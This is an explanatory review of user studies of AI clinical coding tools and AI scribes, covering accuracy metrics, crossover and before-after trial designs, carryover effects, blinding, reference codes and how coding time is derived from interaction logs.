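# User studies of AI tools for clinical documentation and coding: study design, interaction logs and the measurement of accepted, modified and ignored suggestions

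## What the tools do and what a user study measures

Clinical coding means turning a patient record into standard codes, which hospitals use for payment, statistics and research. The usual catalogue for diagnoses is the International Classification of Diseases, tenth revision (ICD-10). Countries keep their own versions. ICD-10-CM, used in the United States and Taiwan, has more than 70,000 codes, and the Norwegian version has more than 20,000. A coder is anyone who assigns the codes, whatever their profession.

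Two kinds of AI tool have entered clinical documentation and coding. Computer-assisted coding software proposes codes for a person to review and confirm. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign. American hospitals already use computer-assisted coding widely, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress. The briefing cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

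A hospital that buys either tool usually expects a person to check the output, and in a user study researchers observe how people do this. They give coders or clinicians a set of records to work on with the tool and without it. They measure how long the work takes, how good the finished codes or notes are, and whether the user accepted, modified or ignored each suggestion.

### From one discharge summary to its codes

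A discharge summary is the document a hospital doctor writes when a patient leaves. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) follows one such summary through to its codes. The coder was a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which could search the official code books.

The patient had pain in the lower right abdomen. A CT scan showed a 7 mm appendix with signs of inflammation around it, and inflammation in the neighbouring bowel. The doctors never settled on one explanation, so the discharge diagnosis was colitis "vs." acute uncomplicated appendicitis. The patient's history included obstructive sleep apnoea.

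The model looked up colitis, appendicitis and apnoea in the alphabetical index, then checked the candidates in the full code list. Among the appendicitis codes, K35.80 fits, but K35.2 and K35.3 do not because the note records no peritonitis. Medical knowledge alone is not enough to decide whether to code the uncertain diagnoses. Under the American guidelines, coders must treat an uncertain diagnosis as confirmed for inpatients but must not code it for outpatients. This patient is an inpatient and so gets both K35.80 and K52.9, the code for colitis. The swollen lymph nodes and raised white cell count get no codes because they are part of the inflammation.

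The model added a code for the patient's sleep apnoea, G47.33, on the ground that a chronic condition belongs in an inpatient record. The human annotators had left it out because nobody treated the condition during the stay. Yock and colleagues scored the code as an error but called the model's reasoning defensible. Every figure below depends on reference codes, the codes a study treats as correct, and these include judgement calls like this one.

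### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the reference codes for a record are {A, B, C} and a coder assigns {A, B, D}.

- Precision is the share of assigned codes that are right. A and B are right, D is wrong, so precision is 2/3.
- Recall is the share of reference codes that the coder found. The coder found A and B and missed C, so recall is 2/3.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here that is 2 × (2/3) × (2/3) / (4/3), which is again 2/3.

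Precision, recall and F1 are equal here only because the coder assigned as many codes as the reference contains. In the appendicitis case, the model assigned three codes, including both of the codes in the reference, so recall was 1, precision 2/3 and F1 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either of them is low. A tool that lists fifty codes to find the same two has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.04 and its F1 about 0.08.

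Researchers usually pool the codes of all records before calculating the score (the "micro" version), which lets common diagnoses dominate it. They also usually require an exact match, which can be harsh because some codes barely differ. *Improving Quality of ICD-10 Coding Using AI* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of K14.8, "Other diseases of tongue", and K14.9, "Disease of tongue, unspecified". Choosing the wrong one of these is scored the same as choosing an unrelated code.

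### Who codes, and what hangs on it

In the United States, specially trained medical coders read the visit summary and other documents, then assign the codes that go on the insurance claim. Taiwan has certified coding specialists, who take 22 minutes on average to code one inpatient record, according to *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026). In Scandinavia, junior doctors commonly assign the codes and medical secretaries check them, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025). A result from one of these settings may not carry over to another, because the unaided coders whom the tool has to improve on have different training.

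Chomutare and colleagues link the Scandinavian arrangement to poor coding. They cite a Swedish authority that found 22% of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were miscoded, and Norwegian auditors who found up to 40% miscoded for lung diseases. The auditors reviewed selected records from 2017, so the 40% is not a national rate. Professional coders also make mistakes. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, cite agreement between coders as low as 60 to 80% on complex cases, and error rates from 3 to 30%.

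More than 30 countries pay hospitals by diagnosis-related group. An admission's codes determine its group, and each group has a fixed payment. Chen, Hsu and Chen tested how easily a single code changes that payment. They took 20 diagnosis codes, deleted each in turn from the admissions where it was a secondary diagnosis, and ran the American grouping software again. Deleting the code moved admissions to another group for only 6 of the 20. Deleting the code for anaemia after acute bleeding did so in 8.6% of cases, while deleting the code for ventilator-associated pneumonia never did. Many single errors of this kind therefore don't affect payment, though a few do. Health authorities also count these codes to judge the volume and quality of care, and a wrong code is an error in those statistics even when it doesn't affect payment.

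### Three ways the output reaches the user

The first form is a list to pick from. Easy-ICD, the tool in a Norwegian and Swedish trial, shows the coder five to seven codes beside the note. Five come from a language model and two from a simpler program that compares the wording of the note with the code descriptions, so the list is shorter when the two overlap. No code is accepted unless the coder selects it.

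Software can also fill in codes or labels before the user sees the record. The user then accepts an entry by leaving it in place and saving the record, and has to act to remove it. The finished record doesn't show whether anyone checked a code, so the choice of default affects any count of acceptances. GAO notes that the newest coding tools may assign codes without a human coder.

An AI scribe writes a full draft note, which the clinician reads, edits and signs. By signing, the clinician accepts everything left in the note. A draft contains many separate statements (symptoms, findings, doses, a plan), so a clinician can correct one, overlook another and sign for both. "Accepted" and "modified" are therefore poor labels for a whole note, which usually contains both accepted and modified statements.

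### How well models code unaided in 2026

Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, let nine AI models look up similar descriptions before choosing diagnosis codes for 500 emergency visits, and the results matched or beat those of humans, according to its *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*. Papers on these tools often open with a pessimistic remark about full automation, which Chomutare and colleagues called "nearly impossible" with current methods in their 2025 trial report. A much-cited test from April 2024 also gave reason for pessimism. Mount Sinai researchers gave GPT-4 and three other general models the descriptions of codes and asked for the codes, and all four got fewer than half right, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Both the remark and the test are now out of date. The models in that test are several generations old, and they worked without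 a code book.

Coding a whole hospital stay is harder, and the best general models are still far from reliable at it. Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026) is a benchmark of 2,755 patient records, each covering a stay from admission to discharge. Two certified coders coded every record independently and then settled their differences. On 19 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the 109 models with 63.57% accuracy, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 59.06%. The later Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.80%. The list does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2. Most errors were diagnoses that the model omitted, and models did worst on mental health and on the codes for circumstances that affect a patient's care. Vals AI gives no score for a human coder working alone. The agreement rates of 60 to 80% on complex cases suggest that a human coder would also score below 100%, though agreement and accuracy are different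 measures.

A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the material and task researchers give it. Yock and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model, on American discharge summaries. Access to the code books raised its F1 on rare codes from 0.18 to 0.35, but on common codes only from 0.50 to 0.58. Of all the codes it submitted, 56% were correct, so a reviewer would have had to delete nearly half. Another system, which ran the same model through a fixed sequence of steps, scored 0.56 on rare codes but almost zero on injuries, where the guidelines require additional codes for how and where the accident happened. *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from 0.39 to 0.70 for one system built on the old GPT-4o, depending on the test set. *Large language models as medical code selectors* reports that 28 of 33 models score above 0.8 on the narrower task of matching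 a short phrase to a primary-care code from a list of candidates. GAO repeats one vendor's figure of more than 95% accuracy at a health system with five hospitals, and adds that few independent studies exist.

Models are better at drafting notes than at coding. On Vals AI's *MedScribe* (2026), a checklist test of notes drafted from 80 consultation transcripts, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.43% in October 2026. In *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works*, Krishnan (2026) attributes the difference to the tasks: a visit note is mostly summary, while coding means applying strict rules about which code takes precedence. But a checklist only establishes that the required content is there, and readers who compare AI notes with human ones have been less impressed. In a 2026 evaluation by the US Veterans Health Administration, reported in the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy, 11 AI scribes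 and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same kind of recorded visits, and the scribes' notes were consistently worse. The gap was narrower in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, where reviewers fully trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the doctors'.

### Why the model's score does not predict the user's result

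Results from actual users don't match the tool's own score, so an F1 of 0.9 for a tool doesn't necessarily mean its users will perform about that well.

Chomutare and colleagues summarise a Taiwanese user study of a tool whose F1 lay between 0.62 and 0.72. The coders' median F1 rose from 0.83 without the tool to 0.92 with it, even though the tool alone was clearly worse than they were. This can happen when the tool and the coder miss different things and the coder can recognise a good suggestion on sight.

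Easy-ICD's model reached an F1 of 0.88 for its top five predictions in technical tests, but participants were not significantly more accurate when they used its list. They coded 67% of the longer notes and 70% of the shorter ones correctly with the list, against 62% and 60% without it, and neither difference was statistically significant. The F1 score can't be compared directly with these percentages because F1 and accuracy are different measures and a senior coder had recoded the trial notes.

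A model's F1 score doesn't reliably predict how much time it will save, either. In the trial by Dai and colleagues at a hospital in Kaohsiung, the model that saved the most time on average had an F1 of 0.53 on the trial's records, while a model with an F1 above 0.75 saved less. A score from one hospital also may not hold at another. The best version of the more accurate model had an F1 of 0.78 at its home hospital and 0.64 at another.

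The model's score doesn't measure how people respond to right and wrong suggestions. Chen, Hsu and Chen simulated part of this. Their best model had an F1 of 0.59 on its own. They sent the fifth of admissions with the most money at stake to a simulated reviewer. F1 rose to 0.74 if the reviewer fixed every error and to 0.70 if the reviewer missed 30% of them. The simulation overstates reviewers' accuracy because real reviewers sometimes replace a right code with a wrong one, and the simulated reviewer never did.

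Over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. If a reviewer received the appendicitis record with the model's three codes filled in, keeping the sleep apnoea code would be over-reliance (by that study's reference codes), and deleting the colitis code because the diagnosis was uncertain would be under-reliance. Automation bias is the broader tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own checking. It leads to over-reliance, and it also causes errors where there is no suggestion to accept. A coder who finds all the proposed codes correct and stops reading will miss any diagnosis the software missed, and missed diagnoses are the most common error on MedCode.

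A count of acceptances shows none of this. Suppose 80 out of 100 suggestions are right. One coder reads carefully and accepts exactly those 80. Another accepts 80 at random, which on average means accepting 64 right suggestions and 16 wrong ones, and rejecting 16 right ones. Both coders have an acceptance rate of 80%, so a researcher has to know which suggestions were wrong to tell them apart. The Easy-ICD protocol therefore includes a planned count of how often coders adopted wrong suggestions.

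## Assigning coders and notes to AI and no-AI conditions

Researchers studying a coding tool want to know how the same person would have coded the same note without it. They can't get independent results by having a coder code the same note twice in quick succession, because the coder will remember the first answer. Researchers therefore give each coder different notes in the two conditions, compare different coders, or switch the tool on and off over several weeks. Each of these designs lets something besides the AI differ between the conditions, and the reliability of the result depends on how well the researchers control that difference.

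Few researchers have timed people using such tools. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, includes 11 on administrative and documentation work, only three of which measured efficiency objectively, for example by coding time. Three studies of diagnosis coding, two from Taiwan and one from Scandinavia, illustrate the main designs.

### Without the tool first, then with it

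In the simplest design, which is still common, coders work without the tool for a while and then with it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this design in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, the Taiwanese study mentioned earlier. They had trained a neural network, now long out of date, on records from National Taiwan University Hospital, and they tested it with nine coders on notes from Far Eastern Memorial Hospital.

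One study used 60 randomly drawn discharge notes and nine coders. The most experienced coder set the reference codes, and the other eight worked in four pairs. In the first part, each pair coded 10 notes unaided. In the second, each pair coded five other notes with the model's predicted codes provided.

The gain in median F1 reported earlier, from 0.832 to 0.922, was statistically significant. The coders' median time barely changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds. Individual results varied a lot: the weakest coder's F1 rose from 0.652 to 0.892, while the best coder's fell from 0.980 to 0.951. Five coders got faster and three got slower.

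Comparing coders with themselves controls for differences in skill, but not for differences between the notes. If the 20 notes in the second part were easier than the 40 in the first, F1 would have risen even without the model. Random selection makes a large imbalance unlikely, but each coder's score with the tool rests on only five notes. The coders had also just practised on ten notes when they received the tool, so some of the gain could come from practice.

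Chen and colleagues suggest that the tool saved no time because the coders were new to it and the notes were relatively simple. The second reason is plausible, since the coders said they normally need 20 to 40 minutes for a case, yet none averaged more than 8 minutes 19 seconds in the experiment. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the platform cut coding from 20–40 minutes to 30 seconds, which is the time the model takes to predict the codes and doesn't include checking them.

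### Half the coders start with the tool

In a crossover trial, each participant works under both conditions, and participants are allocated to different orders to account for practice effects. Chomutare and colleagues tested Easy-ICD this way, over the web, in a single sitting of 40 to 60 minutes. They invited more than 100 coders, of whom 17 enrolled and 15 produced complete data. These 15 were eight Swedes and seven Norwegians, mostly with more than five years of experience. The trial mainly targeted nurses trained in coding, but doctors and other coding specialists could also take part.

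All the coders worked through the same 20 Swedish discharge summaries from a gastrointestinal department, always coding the ten long ones (averaging 307 words) before the ten short ones (averaging 166 words). The screen had the same layout and functions in both conditions, including a search box for codes, but showed a list of suggestions beside the note only when the tool was on. This matched screen is one of the trial's strengths, because if the unaided coders had used their hospital's ordinary software, problems with its interface could have been mistaken for a benefit of the AI.

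The web application put each new participant in the opposite group from the previous one. Chomutare and colleagues call this randomisation, but it is strict alternation, so anyone who knows the last allocation can predict the next. In a clinic, a doctor could use this to hold a patient back until the preferred treatment came up. In this study, the software made the allocation and the participants arrived anonymously, so there was little opportunity to influence it.

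The results for the two groups were as follows, with median seconds per note and the share of notes coded correctly.

| | Long notes, coded first | Short notes, coded second |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (9 coders) | Without AI: 270 s, 62% | With AI: 119 s, 70% |
| Group 2 (6 coders) | With AI: 121.5 s, 67% | Without AI: 101.5 s, 60% |

Chomutare and colleagues compared the groups within each column. On long notes, the tool saved an estimated 123 seconds per note (95% confidence interval 81 to 164). This figure is the statistical test's estimate of the typical difference between notes in the two groups, so it doesn't equal the gap between the medians. On short notes, coders with the tool were 11 seconds slower, but the difference was not significant. Neither difference in accuracy was significant, but the confidence intervals are wide. On long notes, the interval runs from a decrease of 11 percentage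 points with the tool to an increase of almost 20. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the tool leaves accuracy unchanged.

Each of these comparisons is between different groups of people, which gives up the main advantage of a crossover, as Chomutare and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted separate results for long and short notes, and thought it wrong to compare a coder's time on long notes with the same coder's time on short ones.

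A standard crossover analysis can handle notes of different lengths, at least for the average effect. It starts with a coder's time on a long note minus the same coder's time on a short one.

- In group 1 this difference is the extra time for length *plus* the time the tool saves, because these coders had the tool only for the short notes.
- In group 2 it is the extra time for length *minus* the time the tool saves.

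Subtracting the second group's difference from the first group's removes the effect of note length and leaves twice the time saved. Each coder's personal speed also cancels out, because it affects both of that coder's times equally. The group medians give rough differences of 151 and 20 seconds. Half the gap between them is about 65 seconds saved per note, averaged over long and short notes.

The contrast between long and short notes is much less secure than this average. If the coders in group 1 were slower than those in group 2, the tool's time savings would look larger than they really were on long notes and smaller on short ones, which is the pattern in the table. Group 1 may well have been slower, because six of its nine coders were Norwegians reading Swedish, compared with one of the six in group 2. The trial's main conclusion, that the tool is more useful for longer notes, depends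 on the two groups being equally fast.

The fixed order also confounds note length with practice and fatigue, because every coder worked on the long notes first and the short notes later. A trial could avoid this by putting five long and five short notes in each period. Every coder would then handle both lengths with and without the tool, so the researchers could estimate the saving for each length within the same coders.

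### What changed between the Easy-ICD protocol and the trial

In the Easy-ICD protocol, published before the study had results, Chomutare and colleagues aimed for up to 30 participants, twice the number they later analysed. Recruitment ran from November 2023 to May 2024 and stopped when the money ran out. Some coders worried that AI would take their jobs, and project staff reported that some people saw the study as a test of their normal work. Those who took part were probably more comfortable than average with new technology, which limits how far the result applies to a whole department.

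The protocol specified paired tests, which compare each coder with themselves, but the final analysis compared the groups instead. This is the most important of the changes, because pairing helps a great deal in a trial with few participants.

Chomutare and colleagues also dropped the planned usability survey, a standard questionnaire at the end of the session, because they expected participants to be exhausted by then. They used star ratings of the suggestions instead, but coders rated only 55 of the 150 notes they coded with the tool, and those who choose to rate may not be typical.

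The protocol called for two professional coders to set the reference codes independently and then settle their differences. According to the trial report, a single senior Swedish coder recoded the notes and could discuss difficult ones with a Norwegian colleague. The protocol also included F1 scores, which give credit for a partly correct set of codes, but the report gives only the share of notes coded correctly. It also omits the planned count of wrong suggestions that coders adopted.

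The definition of a "long" note also seems to have changed between the protocol and the trial. The protocol set the threshold at 512 tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. The long notes in the trial averaged 307 words, with a standard deviation of 90. A note can have more tokens than words, but many of these notes would probably have counted as short under the protocol.

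The 123 seconds come from an analysis the authors chose after publishing a different plan, so the trial should carry less weight than one that followed its protocol. The changes do not suggest that the authors were trying to get a better result. They explain most of the changes, and they report a disappointing accuracy result for their tool.

### Rotating coders by the week in live work

Dai and colleagues ran their trial in the coding department of the Kaohsiung hospital, on records that the staff had to code anyway. Eleven certified specialists enrolled, but one, who was close to retirement, refused to use the AI screen and withdrew. The other ten averaged 12 years of experience.

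Each coder followed a schedule that alternated from week to week between manual coding and coding with suggestions from one of three models. HAN is an older type of neural network that highlights the terms behind its predictions. PubMedGPT-2 is a small language model trained on biomedical abstracts, and BioMistral is a larger, newer one. Between October and December 2024, the coders processed 12,455 discharge summaries, of which 10,688 passed the researchers' quality checks. The Easy-ICD analysis included 300 coded notes.

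Studying coders during live work also makes the conditions realistic. The coders handled records from the whole hospital, chose from the full catalogue, worked at their real pace and stayed responsible for codes that would go on a claim. Easy-ICD's participants spent a few minutes on each note, whereas an inpatient record takes 22 minutes on average in Taiwan. A tool that shortens the reading of one summary may save a smaller share of the time on that longer job, or a larger share if it points the coder to the right part of the record. Determining which requires a trial in routine work.

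All three models reduced average coding time compared with manual coding, and every reduction was highly significant. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and then HAN. The paper reports the seconds saved only in a bar chart.

Dai and colleagues report the accuracy of the models, but they don't compare the coders' accuracy with and without AI. Their article therefore doesn't support the second half of their claim that the AI reduced coding time "while maintaining accuracy".

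Such evidence usually comes from a set of reference codes, which live work doesn't produce because only one coder codes each record, once. The F1 scores for the trial's records seem to treat the codes that the coders saved as correct, but those codes can't be used to test the coders who chose them. They may also inflate the model's scores, because every wrong suggestion that a coder accepts counts as a correct prediction. For a fairer check, a senior coder could feasibly have recoded a few hundred records drawn at random from each condition, without knowing which condition they came from.

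### How rising use mixes the AI with the calendar

Coders used AI for 37% of the summaries in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. If they had used the four ways of working equally often, the figure would have been about 75% every month. The manual records therefore come disproportionately from October and the AI records from November and December, so a comparison of manual and AI coding is also partly a comparison of earlier and later months.

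Suppose the AI has no effect and coders handle the same number of records each month. They speed up from 10 minutes a record in October to 9 in November and 8 in December. With the actual monthly shares of manual and AI records, the manual records would average 9.6 minutes and the AI records 8.7. The AI would appear to save 50 seconds per record, and with more than 10,000 records that difference would easily be statistically significant.

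Nobody knows whether the Kaohsiung coders sped up. They had used the coding screen for manual entry since February 2023, so learning the software is an unlikely cause of any speed-up, but changes in workload, staffing or patient mix remain possible. Dai and colleagues say that they did not include the week as a variable in their main analysis and that their estimates are not fully separated from such trends. Including the week would have been a simple remedy, provided enough manual records remained in December for comparison.

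Hospitals bill long admissions in monthly instalments, so one patient can generate several coding episodes and be counted several times in the monthly percentages. The trial's schedule also ended early because Taiwan moved to a new version of ICD-10-CM, a change that wouldn't have forced a laboratory study to stop. As a result, the coders' exposure to the models was only roughly balanced.

### What coders carry over from one condition to the next

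Any design in which the same people work with and without AI assumes that the first condition leaves no trace in the second. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with the way users change as they go on using the tool. They distinguish four effects, each a comparison at a given moment:

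- The immediate effect (δ) compares someone who uses the tool for the first time with someone who has never had it.
- The habituation effect (Δ) compares someone who has used it all along with someone using it for the first time.
- The global effect (τ) compares someone who has used it all along with someone who has never had it. It equals δ + Δ.
- The skilling effect (λ) compares someone who has just lost the tool after using it with someone who has never had it. If it is negative, people have lost skill.

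A hospital planning to buy a tool mostly wants to know τ after months of use, but a short trial gives an estimate closer to δ. The two can have opposite signs, for instance when a tool helps at first but later makes its users careless.

These definitions help interpret Easy-ICD's result for short notes. At the eleventh note, group 1 received the tool for the first time and group 2 lost it. The difference between their results is δ − λ, so it measures the benefit of the tool only if λ is zero. If ten notes with suggestions had taught group 2 which digestive codes come up most often, its coders would have been faster on the short notes even without the tool, and the tool would have seemed to save less time than it did. This could also explain the missing benefit on short notes, besides their length and the difference between the groups.

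Chomutare and colleagues decided against a washout, a break between the periods, because they feared that participants wouldn't return. They also argued that carryover would be small because the notes were different and nobody could memorise the answers. Participants could still have carried over a better knowledge of the codes, however. In the final report, they recommend washouts for future trials.

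*MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had four coders, two novices and two with two to five years of experience, code the same 100 Chinese records three times, with three weeks between rounds. They coded once with the paper's own tool, once with an older tool and once unaided. With the new tool, the novices were 8.65% more accurate and 34% faster than when unaided. The more experienced pair were 3.35% more accurate and 37% faster.

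Using the same records in every round removes any difference in difficulty, which neither Easy-ICD nor the before-after study could do for individual coders. However, coders may recognise a striking case even after three weeks. A break also doesn't remove skill gained in an earlier round, and You and colleagues don't report varying the order to balance it out. Including a second tool was useful, because the experienced coders were hardly more accurate with the older tool than alone, so seeing suggestions was not enough to improve their work.

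Frequent switching can also hide habits that would form under constant use. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a person's chance of agreeing with the algorithm rises with recent exposure to it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a coder agrees with the AI's code 70% of the time when the tool is new, and that agreement rises in proportion to the share of recent work done with AI, reaching 90% after months of constant use. In a trial that switches the AI on for a random half of the notes, that share stays near one half and agreement near 80%, so the trial would measure only half of the growth in automation bias. Weekly rotation can cause the same error because regular manual weeks interrupt the habit.

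They propose staggering when assistance starts and ends. Some participants always have the tool, some never have it, some receive it at different times, and some lose it at different times. In a two-period trial, this means adding two groups to Easy-ICD's design, one that keeps the tool throughout and one that never gets it.

A trial with T periods needs at least 2T participants, so 13 weekly periods would require 26 coders, but Kaohsiung had only ten. The mathematics also assumes a single recommendation and a yes-or-no decision, which is simpler than choosing several codes from a list, although Wang and Baiocchi expect the same concepts to apply to language models. A small coding department could probably manage two or three long periods, with a few coders who never switch.

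### Who knows that the AI is on

Coders can see whether a screen contains suggestions, so they know which condition they are in. Chomutare and colleagues chose not to build a placebo assistant to hide this, arguing that blinding was unnecessary because time and accuracy are objective outcomes. Measuring time doesn't depend on an observer's opinion, but the coder decides how long to spend on a note, and someone who knows that the researchers hope for faster work may check less or stop sooner.

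In the Kaohsiung study, coders knew when they had AI assistance but not which of the three models they were using. This makes comparisons between the models fairer than comparisons with manual coding. BioMistral did best in the 1,947 satisfaction ratings, which its name can't have influenced.

The partial blinding also accidentally produced something close to a placebo. On the trial's own records, HAN found only 17% of the reference codes, and two thirds of the codes it proposed were wrong. Its F1 was 0.22, down from 0.53 on the test data. Coders were less satisfied with HAN, yet they still worked significantly faster with it than without AI. Correct suggestions can explain little of that gain. The highlighted terms may have helped coders find the relevant passages, or the comparison may reflect the difference between October and December. Coders may also have worked faster simply because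 they were in an AI week. Any of these causes could also account for part of the time saved with the two better models.

Blinding is easier and more important for the people who set the reference codes. A senior coder who knows which codes the AI proposed may be more likely to choose them. In Easy-ICD both groups were compared with the same reference, so this bias would have favoured whichever group was using the tool.

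### Which notes the coders get

Easy-ICD's 20 notes were a random sample from the model's own test data. The model hadn't seen them in training, but they came from the same collection of gastrointestinal records as its training notes. A tool usually does best on such material. *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the Kaohsiung system, found that the best model's F1 fell from 0.667 on test data to 0.621 on live records from the same hospital. HAN's later fall to 0.22 was far steeper. The before-after study is stronger on this point because its notes came from a hospital that had contributed nothing to the training data.

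Studies that use live records also involve selection. For the 2024 evaluation, Dai and colleagues started with 15,756 discharges and kept 2,632. They excluded nearly half because the payment system under study didn't apply to them, and another third because the electronic record was incomplete. But coders handle incomplete records as part of their normal work, and a tool that reads only text is likely to struggle with them.

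The Easy-ICD notes were easier than daily work in a similar way. Chomutare and colleagues had them checked beforehand to ensure that a coder could assign the codes from the text alone, because participants had no access to laboratory results or drug lists. This makes the comparison fair, since nobody has to guess, but it also removes the searching through other documents that takes up much of a real coder's time.

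The label "long" is also relative. Easy-ICD's long notes had 307 words. You and colleagues report that discharge summaries average about 1,600 words in MIMIC-III, a widely used American collection of hospital records, and about 730 in the Chinese records they studied. If the benefit grows with length, the trial may understate what a tool could save on an American record. But the trend comes from comparing two groups of short notes, coded by two small groups of coders, so it only weakly supports a prediction about notes five times as long.

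### One chapter of the catalogue

Easy-ICD suggests only codes that begin with K, the ICD-10 chapter on diseases of the digestive system. Its model covers 415 codes, a small fraction of the full catalogue. The researchers told participants to consider other codes only if no K-code was appropriate.

The restriction helps the model, which has fewer ways to go wrong, but it also helps the unaided coder, who has a much smaller range to search. Chomutare and colleagues suggest that accuracy didn't improve significantly partly because the task was easier than ordinary coding and the participants were skilled and motivated. However, coders without the tool got only about six notes in ten right, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

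The larger loss from limiting a trial to one chapter is that fewer kinds of error can occur. In the appendicitis case described earlier, the codes for appendicitis and colitis both begin with K, but the disputed code for sleep apnoea begins with G and would have fallen outside the task. Coders of a full record have to notice chronic conditions and complications that a summary mentions only in passing. A one-chapter trial can't show whether they still look for such diagnoses when they have a list of suggestions. The Kaohsiung coders worked with the whole catalogue, so their study is a better place to look for this effect, but without independent reference codes nobody can count what they missed.

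### Who sets the reference codes

Both studies that measured coders' accuracy in Taiwan and Scandinavia relied mainly on one senior person's judgement. Coders often differ on complex cases, so a second expert would probably have disagreed with that person on some codes.

If the expert's errors are unrelated to the AI, they favour neither condition but shrink the measured difference between them. Suppose a tool raises true accuracy from 70% to 80%, and the reference is wrong for one note in ten. A coder who codes such a note correctly is marked wrong. If no coder makes the same mistake as the expert, measured accuracy would be 63% without the tool and 72% with it, so the gain shrinks from ten points to nine. The loss is modest, but it can matter in a small trial, which has little statistical power to spare.

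Errors that the expert shares with the model are more serious. A model trained on codes that a hospital's staff assigned also learns their local habits. If the senior coder has the same habits, participants who follow the model's suggestions will match the reference more often, whether or not the codes comply with the official rules. Easy-ICD could have this problem. Its model learned from Swedish records, a Swedish coder set the reference, and almost half of the participants were Norwegians, who may have learned different conventions. Some of the codes counted as their errors could be normal practice in Norway.

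When two experts code each note independently, their disagreements show where the answer is open to dispute, although this doesn't remove any habit they share. Researchers can then report how often the experts agreed and repeat the analysis without the disputed notes. If the tool's advantage disappears without them, the tool was helping coders agree with the reference on judgement calls rather than avoid clear mistakes.

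## What the log records and how time is calculated from it

The coding times from Scandinavia and Kaohsiung come from interaction logs, which are time-stamped records of what the software displayed and what the user did. Chomutare and colleagues report that Easy-ICD's web application stored every suggestion, along with every click and selection and its exact time. Such a log lists actions, so researchers have to decide how to calculate a time per note from it. Different rules can give very different times for the same work.

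### The record of one note

For each note, a usable log records which note it was, who coded it, whether the AI was on, and which version of the model supplied the suggestions. It also records, with the time of each event, every suggestion displayed and its rank in the list, every search, click, selection and deletion, and the final set of codes.

Some of this data is easy to leave out and hard to recover later. The software has to save suggestions when it displays them, because those that nobody selects leave no trace in the finished record. Rank matters because a coder who always takes the top suggestion can make as many selections as one who reads the whole list. Display time matters because models take time to answer, and researchers have to decide whether to count a wait, such as the Taiwanese model's 30 seconds, as coding time.

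Easy-ICD's developers froze their tool before the trial, but a hospital that rents an AI scribe can't, because the vendor can change the software without notice. Afshar and Baumann (2026) point this out in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of a scribe trial at the University of Wisconsin. Clinicians may be using a different version in week 15 than in week 2, so every two weeks Afshar and Baumann tested the daily documentation figures for sudden shifts and looked for the cause when they found one. A version number in the log, if the vendor supplies one, would make the cause much easier to find.

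Here is an invented log of participant 07 coding the appendicitis record described earlier. The record is note 14, the AI is on, and the model version is 1.3. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The note opens after the coder clicks "Next" |
| 0:02 | The software displays five suggestions: (1) K35.80, (2) K52.9, (3) K37, (4) K57.30, (5) K56.7 |
| 0:41 | The coder selects K35.80 from the list |
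| 0:58 | The coder searches for "colitis" |
| 1:10 | The coder selects K51.90, ulcerative colitis, from the search results |
| 3:40 | The coder deletes K51.90 |
| 3:46 | The coder selects K52.9 from the list |
| 3:58 | The coder clicks "Next", and the software saves K35.80 and K52.9 |

A researcher can derive these measures from it:

- **Time on the note:** from 0:00 to 3:58, or 238 seconds.
- **Exposure:** five suggestions, on screen from 0:02 to 3:58, or 236 seconds.
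- **Time to the first selection:** from 0:02 to 0:41, or 39 seconds after the list appeared.
- **Use of the list:** two selections out of five suggestions, at ranks 1 and 2.
- **Work outside the list:** one search and one selection from its results.
- **Revision:** three codes selected, one deleted, two saved.
- **Longest gap between actions:** from 1:10 to 3:40, or 150 seconds, which is 63% of the total.

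The log shows that the coder accepted the first suggestion, passed over the second, searched independently, chose a wrong code and then came back to the list. From the saved codes alone, the coder would appear to have agreed with the top two suggestions. A study that keeps only the final codes loses most of the evidence about how the coder used the AI.

### What happens between the clicks

The log doesn't show what the coder did during the 150-second gap. The coder may have reread the note, looked up the rule on uncertain diagnoses in another window, or answered the phone. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) names this as a limitation of its own data, because logs from a hospital's record system can't fully separate focused work from multitasking and brief interruptions.

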